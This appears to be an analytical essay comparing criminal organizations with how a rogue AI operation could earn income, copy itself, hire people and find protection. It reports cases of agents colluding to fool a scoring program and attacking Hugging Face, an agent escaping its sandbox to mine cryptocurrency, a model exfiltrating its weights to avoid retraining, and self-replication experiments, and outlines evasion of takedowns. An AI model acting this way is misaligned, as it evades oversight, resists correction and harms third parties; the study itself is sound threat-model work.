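| American neighborhood gangs | No | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Present |

All three failures had banned goods to sell and people to recruit, so those two conditions together are not enough for a group to grow large. Every large group clearly had either captured officials or legal businesses that wanted its services, and none of the failures clearly had either. But many of the entries are judgments, and with only three failures, a single new case could break the pattern. Groups may also capture officials because they are already large. That objection applies less to legal businesses. In Bardonecchia, for example, builders needed cheap workers before Lo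 Presti's group had any hold over the town.

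## What AI systems can do without an operator

Even the smallest criminal group starts with people who can rent a room, open a bank account and carry a box. An AI system without an operator can't do any of these things directly. To survive, it would need an income, compute (the chips and electricity it runs on), a way to copy itself before someone shut it down, and people to do jobs that require a body or a legal identity.

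A rogue AI operation has no person or organization in control of it. News reports also use "rogue AI" for an AI system that disobeys a developer who is still running it and can turn it off. A scam or hacking operation in which criminals use AI is not a rogue AI operation, because the criminals choose the targets and keep the money.

As of October 2026, no AI system was publicly known to have sustained itself outside all human control, though a small operation could exist unnoticed. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, wrote on October 9 that AI systems had already broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments, but that full escape was still hypothetical.

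### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known "rogue AI" case of 2026 happened in July, when about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents, which are AI models that take actions on a computer by themselves, in a test of their hacking ability.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report, found that about 1,200 agents were sharing a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents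 risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. In response to a security alert on July 19, OpenAI began stopping the test runs. It later locked away the main model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

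The system misbehaved while its developer was still running it, so the agents did not have to pay for their compute, and OpenAI could stop the runs once it understood what was happening. That took eleven days from the start of the test, although an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May.

Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to trick real people into adding malware to an open-source project. Here too, the testers were still running the models.

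### METR's 2024 analysis

Researchers had worried about a full escape for years. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues called an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new problems "autonomous replication and adaptation". In November 2024, METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a threat in their own right. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents operating on a large scale, though the people who wrote the report disagreed among themselves about the threat.

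At the time, there was little direct evidence that a model could do all the steps. AISI's 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models did well on tasks such as dealing with companies that rent out compute, but struggled to copy themselves onto rented compute and keep their access to it. Experiments since then have shown large improvements in copying, but there is much less evidence about whether models can earn income.

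### Earning enough to keep running

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyze what an AI system would need in order to pay its own way. It breaks even over a given period if

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + wasted attempts

They describe four levels of independence.

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
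| 1 | Uses tools, while a sponsor pays | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its accounts |
| 2 | Covers its own costs | The company hosting it shuts it down |
| 3 | Also copies itself to other hosts | Defenders remove copies faster than it makes them |
| 4 | Also changes its methods and code | Defenders must also keep up with its changes |

Qu and colleagues cite a report of such an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, but they did not build one themselves. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put the rent of an A100, a data-center chip that can run a fairly capable model, at $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. The $200 would cover the chip only at the cheapest rates, with little left for anything else. Running a larger model on two newer chips would cost $840 to $1,344 a week.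 The blogging agent's costs may have been quite different, and its earnings in one good week are weak evidence of what it would earn in the next.

Freelance work might pay better. In a 2025 test, leading agents completed only 2.5 percent of realistic freelance projects to a professional standard. But Air and colleagues cite a METR estimate that the length of tasks that agents can finish alone doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year, so that result is a poor guide to what agents could earn now. A more lasting problem is that few tests measure both earnings and costs. In most tests, an agent that spends $80 on failed attempts before completing a $50 job looks successful.

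In *OpenLife* (2026), six agents had to stay within a running budget. Every use of the model reduced the budget, and an agent that ran out counted as dead. The agents decided what to do each day, but people created accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how agents behave when resources are scarce than of whether they could manage without an operator.

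An agent might also take resources instead of earning them. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Mining turns compute into money without customers, but it is usually profitable only if someone else pays for the chips. This agent, too, was still being run by its developers.

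There is no good public evidence that an AI system has covered all its costs for months without human help. A system that did could use its profits to grow, as Reuter's heroin importer did, but its growth rate would depend on profit margins that nobody has measured.

### Copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published the results of more than 1,000 experiments on copying AI models. They gave a model one instruction, to break into a second computer and install a working AI model there, and then left it alone. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

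| Model | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 only nine months later. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

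Qwen3.6-27B also produced a chain of copies. The researchers started it on a computer in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

These were easy targets. Each had none of the defenses a real company would normally have and one simple weakness, and the researchers told the model where to find it. The target also needed powerful chips, which few computers on the open internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

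A low success rate matters less if a copy can keep trying. To survive, according to Qu and colleagues, new copies must appear faster than defenders remove old ones, much as a cartel has to recruit faster than it loses members. In a separate chain test, the larger Qwen model succeeded in only 6 percent of third-generation attempts. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 tries to make another, or 8 to 17 hours if each took 30 to 60 minutes. Companies typically take about ten days to notice an intruder, which would be long enough to make 14 to 29 new copies. This assumes an endless supply of easy targets, so the actual number would depend heavily on how many machines are vulnerable.

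*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers released an AI-driven worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, into an isolated test network. Individual attacks often failed, but the worm still spread because its copies kept trying.

In both studies people set the model to spread, so the results are most relevant to criminals using AI. A rogue operation could also start that way, if the criminals lost control of their program or abandoned it. A model could start one on its own initiative only if it tried to copy itself without being told to. According to Air and colleagues, AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model copied out its weights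 in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent otherwise. Models can evidently behave this way under particular conditions, but it is unknown how often those conditions would arise in ordinary use.

### Compute outside data centers

If copies could run on cheap household devices, the shortage of vulnerable machines with powerful chips would matter much less. Anthropic tested this in October 2026. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that a small model got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

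Nolan (2026) describes two further experiments in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. In one, researchers split a version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it slowly.

In the other experiment, they put a worm on a simulated network of eight devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model that anyone can download, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but could not carry them out in sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

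Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The researchers' software had launched the AI programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. The instructions seem a minor problem, because a criminal would give the same instructions. The lack of passwords is a more serious problem, because breaking into devices is much of what a real worm has to do.

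Zhou and Freeman think such a worm would spread slowly, doubling every few days, but would be hard to stamp out because it would have no central off switch. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about 1,000 in a month. Those devices might still earn very little, since a model running slowly across 15 TV boxes can do less paid work than one in a data center.

Reviews of the evidence have trouble keeping up with these results. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" in October, because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. But the review covered only systems available up to mid-2025. It also notes that the most realistic tests may never be possible, since no responsible researcher would release a self-copying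 system to see what happens.

Anthropic and OpenAI now put less weight on replication in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously, but the company weakened that rule in 2024 and dropped it in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a category that does not affect whether it can release a model.

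### Hiring people

Some tasks still need a person, but *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) argues that AI agents can already get around their lack of a body by hiring people through freelance platforms. One site, RentAHuman, exists for this purpose. Its listings have included taking photographs, attending a meeting and surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti. In February 2026, an agent advertised for someone to bring its user a Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona.

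David's agent was working for David, and on ordinary freelance platforms a user also has to give the agent a payment card or login details first. Krook's paper is a legal analysis, not an experiment, and some users have called RentAHuman a scam. The paper is therefore evidence that an agent can advertise a job, but not evidence that an agent could manage a workforce by itself.

Krook is mainly concerned with who would be responsible for a crime. An agent could divide the crime into harmless-looking errands, so that the people who ran them might not know enough to be guilty of anything. They would also have little to tell the police, like the workers whom Reuter's heroin wholesaler kept uninformed.

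Jobs that depend on someone's identity are harder to hand to a stranger. Qu and colleagues point out that an AI agent cannot easily open a bank account, so it would probably hold its money in cryptocurrency and deal with services that accept it. For anything else, it would need a person to act under their own name on its behalf. That person could keep the money, close the account or go to the police, and the agent could not sue them.

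## Where a rogue AI operation could grow

The online fraud industry of Southeast Asia is the closest human precedent for a large rogue AI operation. It grew largest where officials or militias protected its buildings, power supply and staff, even though its workers find victims and collect money over the internet and could in principle work from anywhere.

### The fraud compounds

In the most common scheme, known as pig-butchering, a scammer befriends a stranger online, builds trust over weeks or months, and persuades the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries and more than $43.8 billion a year for the Mekong region alone. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025), a court filing, gives higher figures of more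 than 350,000 workers and $50 billion to $75 billion a year for Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar.

Both sets of figures imply that each worker brings in roughly $140,000 to $215,000 a year. One Bangladeshi victim told the UN office that he had to sign an 18-month contract to make $200,000 for the company, or about $133,000 a year. He may never have reached that target, but the target suggests the estimates are the right order of magnitude.

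*UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) gives a newer UNODC estimate that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025. *Scam losses soar in Asia* (The Straits Times, 2026) compares this with $18 billion to $38 billion in 2023. These losses are not the compounds' revenue, because they leave out American and European victims and may include scams run from elsewhere.

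Even the lowest revenue estimate is more than three times Calderoni's estimate for all the Italian mafias combined. But many separate groups share this money, and most of their workers are not members in any ordinary sense. Recruiters lure them with false job offers, guards lock them in, and managers beat or torture those who miss their targets. The largest compounds hold tens of thousands of people and have their own supermarkets and casinos.

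Reuter's theory would predict much smaller operations than these compounds, because online fraud resembles New York's telephone bookmaking, which stayed small and easy to move. A walled compound with thousands of beds is easy to find and impossible to move. The operators probably accepted this because captive workers are cheaper to guard in one place, and because they had already paid off the people who might have raided the compound. Johnny Torrio's breweries were also large because he had paid off the people who might have raided them.

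Some victims interviewed by the UN office had seen police enter compounds and take money from managers. Others said managers knew about raids in advance and moved or hid their workers. The UNODC has concluded that large scam centers "could not exist without some official complicity". In Shwe Kokko, on Myanmar's border with Thailand, a militia called the Karen National Army protected the scam centers. The United States sanctioned the militia in May 2025.

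The best-documented operator is Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with more than 100 businesses in over 30 countries, including a bank. US prosecutors allege that its chairman, Chen Zhi, directed the group to build and run at least ten compounds, paid bribes to foreign officials, and laundered the proceeds partly through the group's gambling and bitcoin-mining businesses. If that is true, one organization combined bribed officials, lawful businesses of its own and a supply of forced recruits.

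### Cambodia's crackdown

In July 2025, under international pressure, Cambodia began a campaign against the compounds. According to ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026), by August 20, 2026 the authorities had raided 624 sites, deported 58,266 foreigners and put 3,477 suspects in pretrial detention. They had also arrested and extradited Chen. The government announced that no compounds remained.

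Independent evidence is less encouraging. Amnesty International's *Cambodia* (2026) lists 86 compounds that the group had identified by April. Amnesty found evidence of state action at only 24 of them, and of mass releases or escapes at seven more. In the full report, *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026), it acknowledges that the state may have acted at some of the others without leaving evidence researchers could find. The 33 compounds new to Amnesty's list may have existed earlier, so the total does not necessarily show a rise from 53 a year before, as press reports described it.

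The government's own figures are also hard to interpret. Island Times' *Two thirds of scam compounds bypassed in Cambodia’s crackdown, Amnesty finds* quotes the responsible minister as saying that some 290,000 foreigners had left voluntarily. That is nearly as many people as the UN estimated worked in scams across the region, so either many of those who left never worked in scams, or the workforce was much larger than estimated.

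The campaign had some effect. A Vietnamese charity that helps trafficking victims told the Associated Press that calls for help had fallen drastically but not stopped. But in September, less than a month after the government declared victory, police in Phnom Penh carried out another operation against scam centers. The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026) describes compounds splitting into smaller operations, some in residential areas, as Reuter's theory predicts when protection weakens.

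Other operators moved abroad, and Le (2026) reports in *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread* that they are regrouping in Myanmar, Vietnam, Timor-Leste and Pakistan. In late October, a recruiter on Telegram offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a night job in Pakistan that appeared to involve video calls with victims of romance scams. The same recruiter wanted a "real model" in Vietnam. Scammers already use AI to fake faces and voices on live calls, but the advertisement suggests that some still find it worth paying a person.

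### Customers no court will serve

The first condition for growth was that people needed protection the state did not provide. A rogue AI operation would need such protection itself, because it could not sue anyone. It would start as a customer for protection, like Reuter's heroin dealer, rather than as a provider, like the mafioso who settles the dealer's disputes.

Cryptocurrency solves part of the problem. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that it lets users open accounts and send money without registration or identification, and that a program can release a payment automatically when certain conditions are met. Such a program can confirm that a report came from a particular website but not that the report is true, so it would be little help in a dispute about whether a hired person did the job properly. Governments can also seize cryptocurrency.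 The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds* values the bitcoin in American custody from that case at about $15 billion.

An AI operation might be able to sell protection to others. Criminals who trade online need somebody to hold payments and settle disputes, and an AI system might do this cheaply. But it would have competitors. The UNODC found that criminal networks in Southeast Asia already sell money laundering, data and payment services to each other, an arrangement one of its officials compared to "corporate franchising".

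An AI operation selling protection would have the best chance with customers who can't call a legal security firm or the police because their own business is illegal. Ordinary companies might also pay to be left alone by hackers, much as Russian shopkeepers paid gangs for protection. But they can already hire legal security firms, which took many clients from Russia's gangs in the 1990s.

### Demand for AI services that lawful providers refuse

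Some people want help from AI that lawful providers won't give, and a criminal market already serves them. *Use of Artificial Intelligence by High Risk Criminal Networks* (Aguilar Antonio, 2025) describes services such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, which write malicious messages and code, and Xanthorox, which is supposed to carry out attacks without direct human control. The claims about Xanthorox's independence may be exaggerated, since sellers of criminal software and sellers of defenses against it both benefit from making it sound powerful. These services are not rogue AI operations, because people own and sell them.

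This market lacks two conditions that made bootlegging so profitable during Prohibition. First, the law in 1920 cut off the supply to nearly every drinker at once, whereas most of what people want from AI is legal. Second, making beer at home took work even when a grocery sold the ingredients, but anyone with suitable hardware can download a capable, ready-made model and run it at home, often with few restrictions. A seller therefore can't charge much more than it costs customers to run a model themselves.

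The profit could become much larger if governments banned a widely used kind of AI and managed to keep downloadable versions scarce. A ban that covered only a few dangerous uses would leave most customers with lawful providers.

An AI operation might not need willing customers, though. The fraud compounds make their money by stealing from victims, not by selling a banned product. Renting one data-center chip of the kind priced by Air and colleagues costs up to about $17,500 a year, so an AI system running on one chip could cover its rent by stealing an eighth as much as the average compound worker does. It would also have to pay launderers, and many such systems would compete for the same victims. Still, the comparison suggests that a rogue operation is more likely to get its income from fraud than from selling forbidden AI services.

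### Officials and data-center owners who can be paid

A rogue AI operation's chips have to be housed somewhere, and whoever controls the building can take a bribe to ignore them. In the bribe-and-threat model, adding a threat reduces the bribe needed. An AI operation could offer money and threaten to expose secrets, but it would have to hire people to make threats of violence.

A data center owner might have a reason to help a rogue AI even without a bribe. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario posted on the forum LessWrong as an alternative to *AI 2027*, describes a cloud company that notices unusual customers paying in cryptocurrency and realizes they are copies of a powerful AI model. If the company reports them, the authorities will probably confiscate the evidence and pay no compensation, so somebody at the company copies the model and sells access to it.

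The story is invented, but the incentives are realistic. A government could make silence less attractive by compensating companies for reporting such customers. The AI would also be in a weak position, because the company renting to it could switch it off, raise the rent or steal it. Varese found that some Russian protection rackets, known as roofs, robbed their own clients, and an AI operation would have even less protection from such treatment.

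One friendly official would rarely be enough to protect a data center, because it also depends on an electricity supplier, an internet connection and deliveries of hardware. Similarly, the New York bookmaker had to worry about four independent agencies. The militias on Myanmar's border could keep the local police away from the compounds, but they could not stop Thailand from cutting off its supply of electricity, fuel and internet access. Operators allegedly replaced the internet connection with Starlink satellite receivers. Electricity is harder to replace, especially for many chips.

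The best place for a rogue operation would therefore have its own power supply and a government or militia that could resist pressure from its neighbors. Such places are fairly rare. Bitcoin mines already occupy some sites with cheap power and little oversight, and the allegations against Prince Group suggest that organized crime can own such mines. Bitcoin-mining chips can't run AI models, but the buildings and power connections could be used for chips that can.

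### Legal businesses willing to deal

A rogue AI operation would need to buy from cloud companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and freelance platforms. Many would deal with it unknowingly, and some might choose not to check who their customer is. In the rogue replication scenario, governments order cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, and the companies object because rogue AIs have become good customers.

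Besides buying from legal firms, the American Mafia enforced illegal agreements for them. The firms could not get this service elsewhere, so they were reluctant to report the Mafia. A company that needs AI labor, however, can get it from a lawful provider, with a contract and someone to complain to. It has little reason to risk prosecution by hiring a rogue AI that might disappear tomorrow.

This might change if a country taxed AI labor heavily or kept it out of certain jobs. Builders in Bardonecchia relied on Rocco Lo Presti for workers they could not legally hire, and some employers might use unregistered AI systems in the same way. Those employers could not report the systems without admitting their own offense. If Dipoppa is right about strong states, stricter enforcement would make secrecy more valuable to them.

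### Copies, removals and chips

The last condition was recruitment that outran losses. The equation that Prieto-Curiel used for cartel members can also describe copies of an AI system, with the shortage of chips taking the place of retirement:

weekly change in copies = rA × (1 − A/K) − eA

Here *A* is the number of copies, *r* is how many new copies each copy makes per week when chips are plentiful, *e* is the share of copies that defenders remove each week, and *K* is how many copies the available chips could run. If *r* is larger than *e*, *A* settles at K × (1 − e/r); otherwise it falls to zero.

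Suppose each copy makes 0.1 new copies a week. The table shows the result under a few invented conditions.

| Case | Copies the chips could run | Removed each week | Number of copies in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 4% | 6,000 |
| Half the chips | 5,000 | 4% | 3,000 |
| Twice the removals | 10,000 | 8% | 2,000 |
| Removals match copying | 10,000 | 10% | 0 |

Restricting access to chips limits how large a rogue AI operation can get but doesn't end it. Taking away half the chips, for example, halves the operation. The only way to end it is to find and shut down copies as fast as they multiply, which works however many chips are available.

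Defenders might be able to remove only a fixed number of copies, such as 50 a week. An operation with fewer than about 530 copies would then die out, and a larger one would grow to about 9,500. As with the Mexican cartels, acting early would therefore take far less effort.

A real operation would also have to pay for its chips or steal them. If the average copy earned less than the cost of its chip, the operation would shrink even if nobody was looking for it.

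### Where the comparison fails

Several of Reuter's obstacles would be weaker for an AI operation than for a gang. Copies of a model wouldn't have to be paid more as the group grows and the risk of informers rises. They don't age, and they start with all the skills of the original. The business also has no founder whose arrest would end it. If the copies share the same goals, they may also be less likely than human partners to cheat each other.

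However, somebody has to pay for each AI copy's chip every week, whether or not the copy earns anything. Renting one data-center chip costs more per week than the Jalisco cartel allegedly paid some of its lowest-ranking members, though a copy may do far more valuable work than a lookout.

It is also unclear how loyal copies would be. The agents in the Hugging Face incident helped each other even when doing so somewhat hindered their own tasks, which suggests that AI systems can cooperate without being told to. But copies that learn from different experiences, or change their own instructions, could develop different goals. A commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 LessWrong post about AI agents that fund themselves, argues that natural selection would favor whichever agents copied themselves best. Those agents might well take chips from the others.

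Investigators could learn a lot from capturing a copy of the AI, even if it stayed loyal to the operation. A captured mafioso can refuse to talk, but investigators who seize a computer can search it for accounts, passwords and messages, unless the operation has encrypted them well. If they recover the model itself, they can run it as often as they like to see how it reacts to a trap.

What they learn might then apply to every other copy. Spreading cocaine over many loads protected the Colombian exporters only because the loads did not all share the same hidden fault. A thousand copies with the same weakness would get less protection from their numbers than a thousand gangsters would.

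A mafia can also hold territory in a way an AI operation can't, because mafiosi live among the people they tax, and their customers and voters have to see them every day. An AI operation would need human partners to hold territory, and those partners could keep it for themselves. A small operation could avoid this problem by spreading over many cheap devices and governing nobody. It would then be more like the New York bookmakers than the Sicilian Mafia, even if it had many copies.

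### Three views of how large it could get

Forecasts of a large rogue AI population usually assume that some people would want one. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* describes a freely downloadable agent that can cover its own costs and make a modest profit. If the agents earned better returns than other investments, people would start huge numbers of them. Governments could also use them against enemies and deny responsibility. Because the agents could store backups anywhere, nobody could recall them all. The post puts the chance of something like this happening in the next few years at roughly 35 percent.

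The rogue replication scenario is similar, with about 100,000 rogue AIs in November 2026 and a million in early 2027. Seventy percent of them exist to earn money, and most of those send some of it to the people who launched them. The November 2026 number appears to have been far too high, since in October there was still no publicly known case of an AI system sustaining itself outside human control. That counts against the scenario's timing more than its logic. Models have become much better at copying themselves over the past two years, and outside investors would solve the problem of credit.

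The view that rogue AI could reach a large scale would be much stronger if a single well-documented agent had paid its own bills for several months and spent the surplus on more chips. Evidence that cloud companies had knowingly kept such agents as customers would also support it, as would a population of copies that recovered quickly after a large shutdown.

Others expect rogue systems to be kept from using most of the world's chips but to be very hard to eliminate. The newest chips are expensive, concentrated in large data centers, and sold by a few companies that governments can regulate. A rogue operation that used many of them would have to make large, regular payments, which may be easier to stop than the crimes that raised the money. Its share of the world's chips would also shrink as older chips wore out and sellers checked the buyers of new ones more carefully.

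But the world already has a very large number of untracked chips. Hundreds of small, separate groups of copies might survive on them, as some hacker networks and insurgencies have survived determined government campaigns. Anthropic's experiments with cheap household devices make this more plausible. In the equation above, *K* would be small, but *e* would stay below *r* because defenders could not find the copies quickly enough.

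If this view is right, takedowns should repeatedly shrink an AI worm or a family of agents without ending it, and most of the surviving copies should be on old or poorly maintained hardware. Strict identity checks for renting chips should noticeably reduce the number of copies. One reader of *The Agentic Clusterfuck* predicts that the first AI worm that copies itself without human help will appear outside the laboratory by July 2027. How long such a worm lasted would be more informative than how fast it first spread.

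The main argument against a large rogue population, made in a reply to the post *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, is that others would already be doing the work. According to the reply, an independent agent would have to compete with companies that run the same model or a better one, with cheaper chips and electricity and established customers. Any of these companies could start another AI worker for less than the independent agent must earn to keep running. The agent would face competition in crime too, because cartels and intelligence agencies would also run AI systems. Governments might even license criminal AI systems of their own to crowd out the uncontrolled ones.

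Suppose a lawful company pays $1.00 an hour to run an AI worker, and a rogue agent pays $1.50 because it needs middlemen and has to keep moving. If competition pushes the price of the work down to $1.20 an hour, the company still makes 20 cents an hour, while the agent loses 30.

The history of crime gives this argument some support. The Calabrians in Verona were experienced and willing to use violence, but the local heroin dealers already had suppliers and customers. Today's fraud groups are in a similar position to those dealers. They have launderers, bank accounts in other people's names and friends in the police, and the UN human rights office reports that they already use AI to write scripts, choose victims and impersonate people. They could replace many of their captive workers with AI before an independent AI agent learned to operate without such groups.

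But competition rarely removes every small operator. New York had dozens of bookmakers even though their profits were thin. An agent that steals its computing power also has much lower costs than the example assumes, although the computers' owners may discover the theft. Criminals can also lose control of those who work for them, as the Colombian exporters did when the Mexican smugglers they hired eventually took over much of their business. If a fraud boss went to prison while his AI agents kept running with access to his money, the agents could become the kind of rogue operation he had been crowding out.

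If criminals, states and lawful companies fill the niche, investigations of suspicious AI agents should keep finding a person or organization that collects the money. Independent agents should earn less as more companies use AI, and fraud groups should need fewer workers without losing income. Every well-documented case so far has had an operator, which fits this view best. However, we would also expect to see operators early on under the other two views, while AI systems can do many of the necessary steps but still depend on someone else for money or chips.
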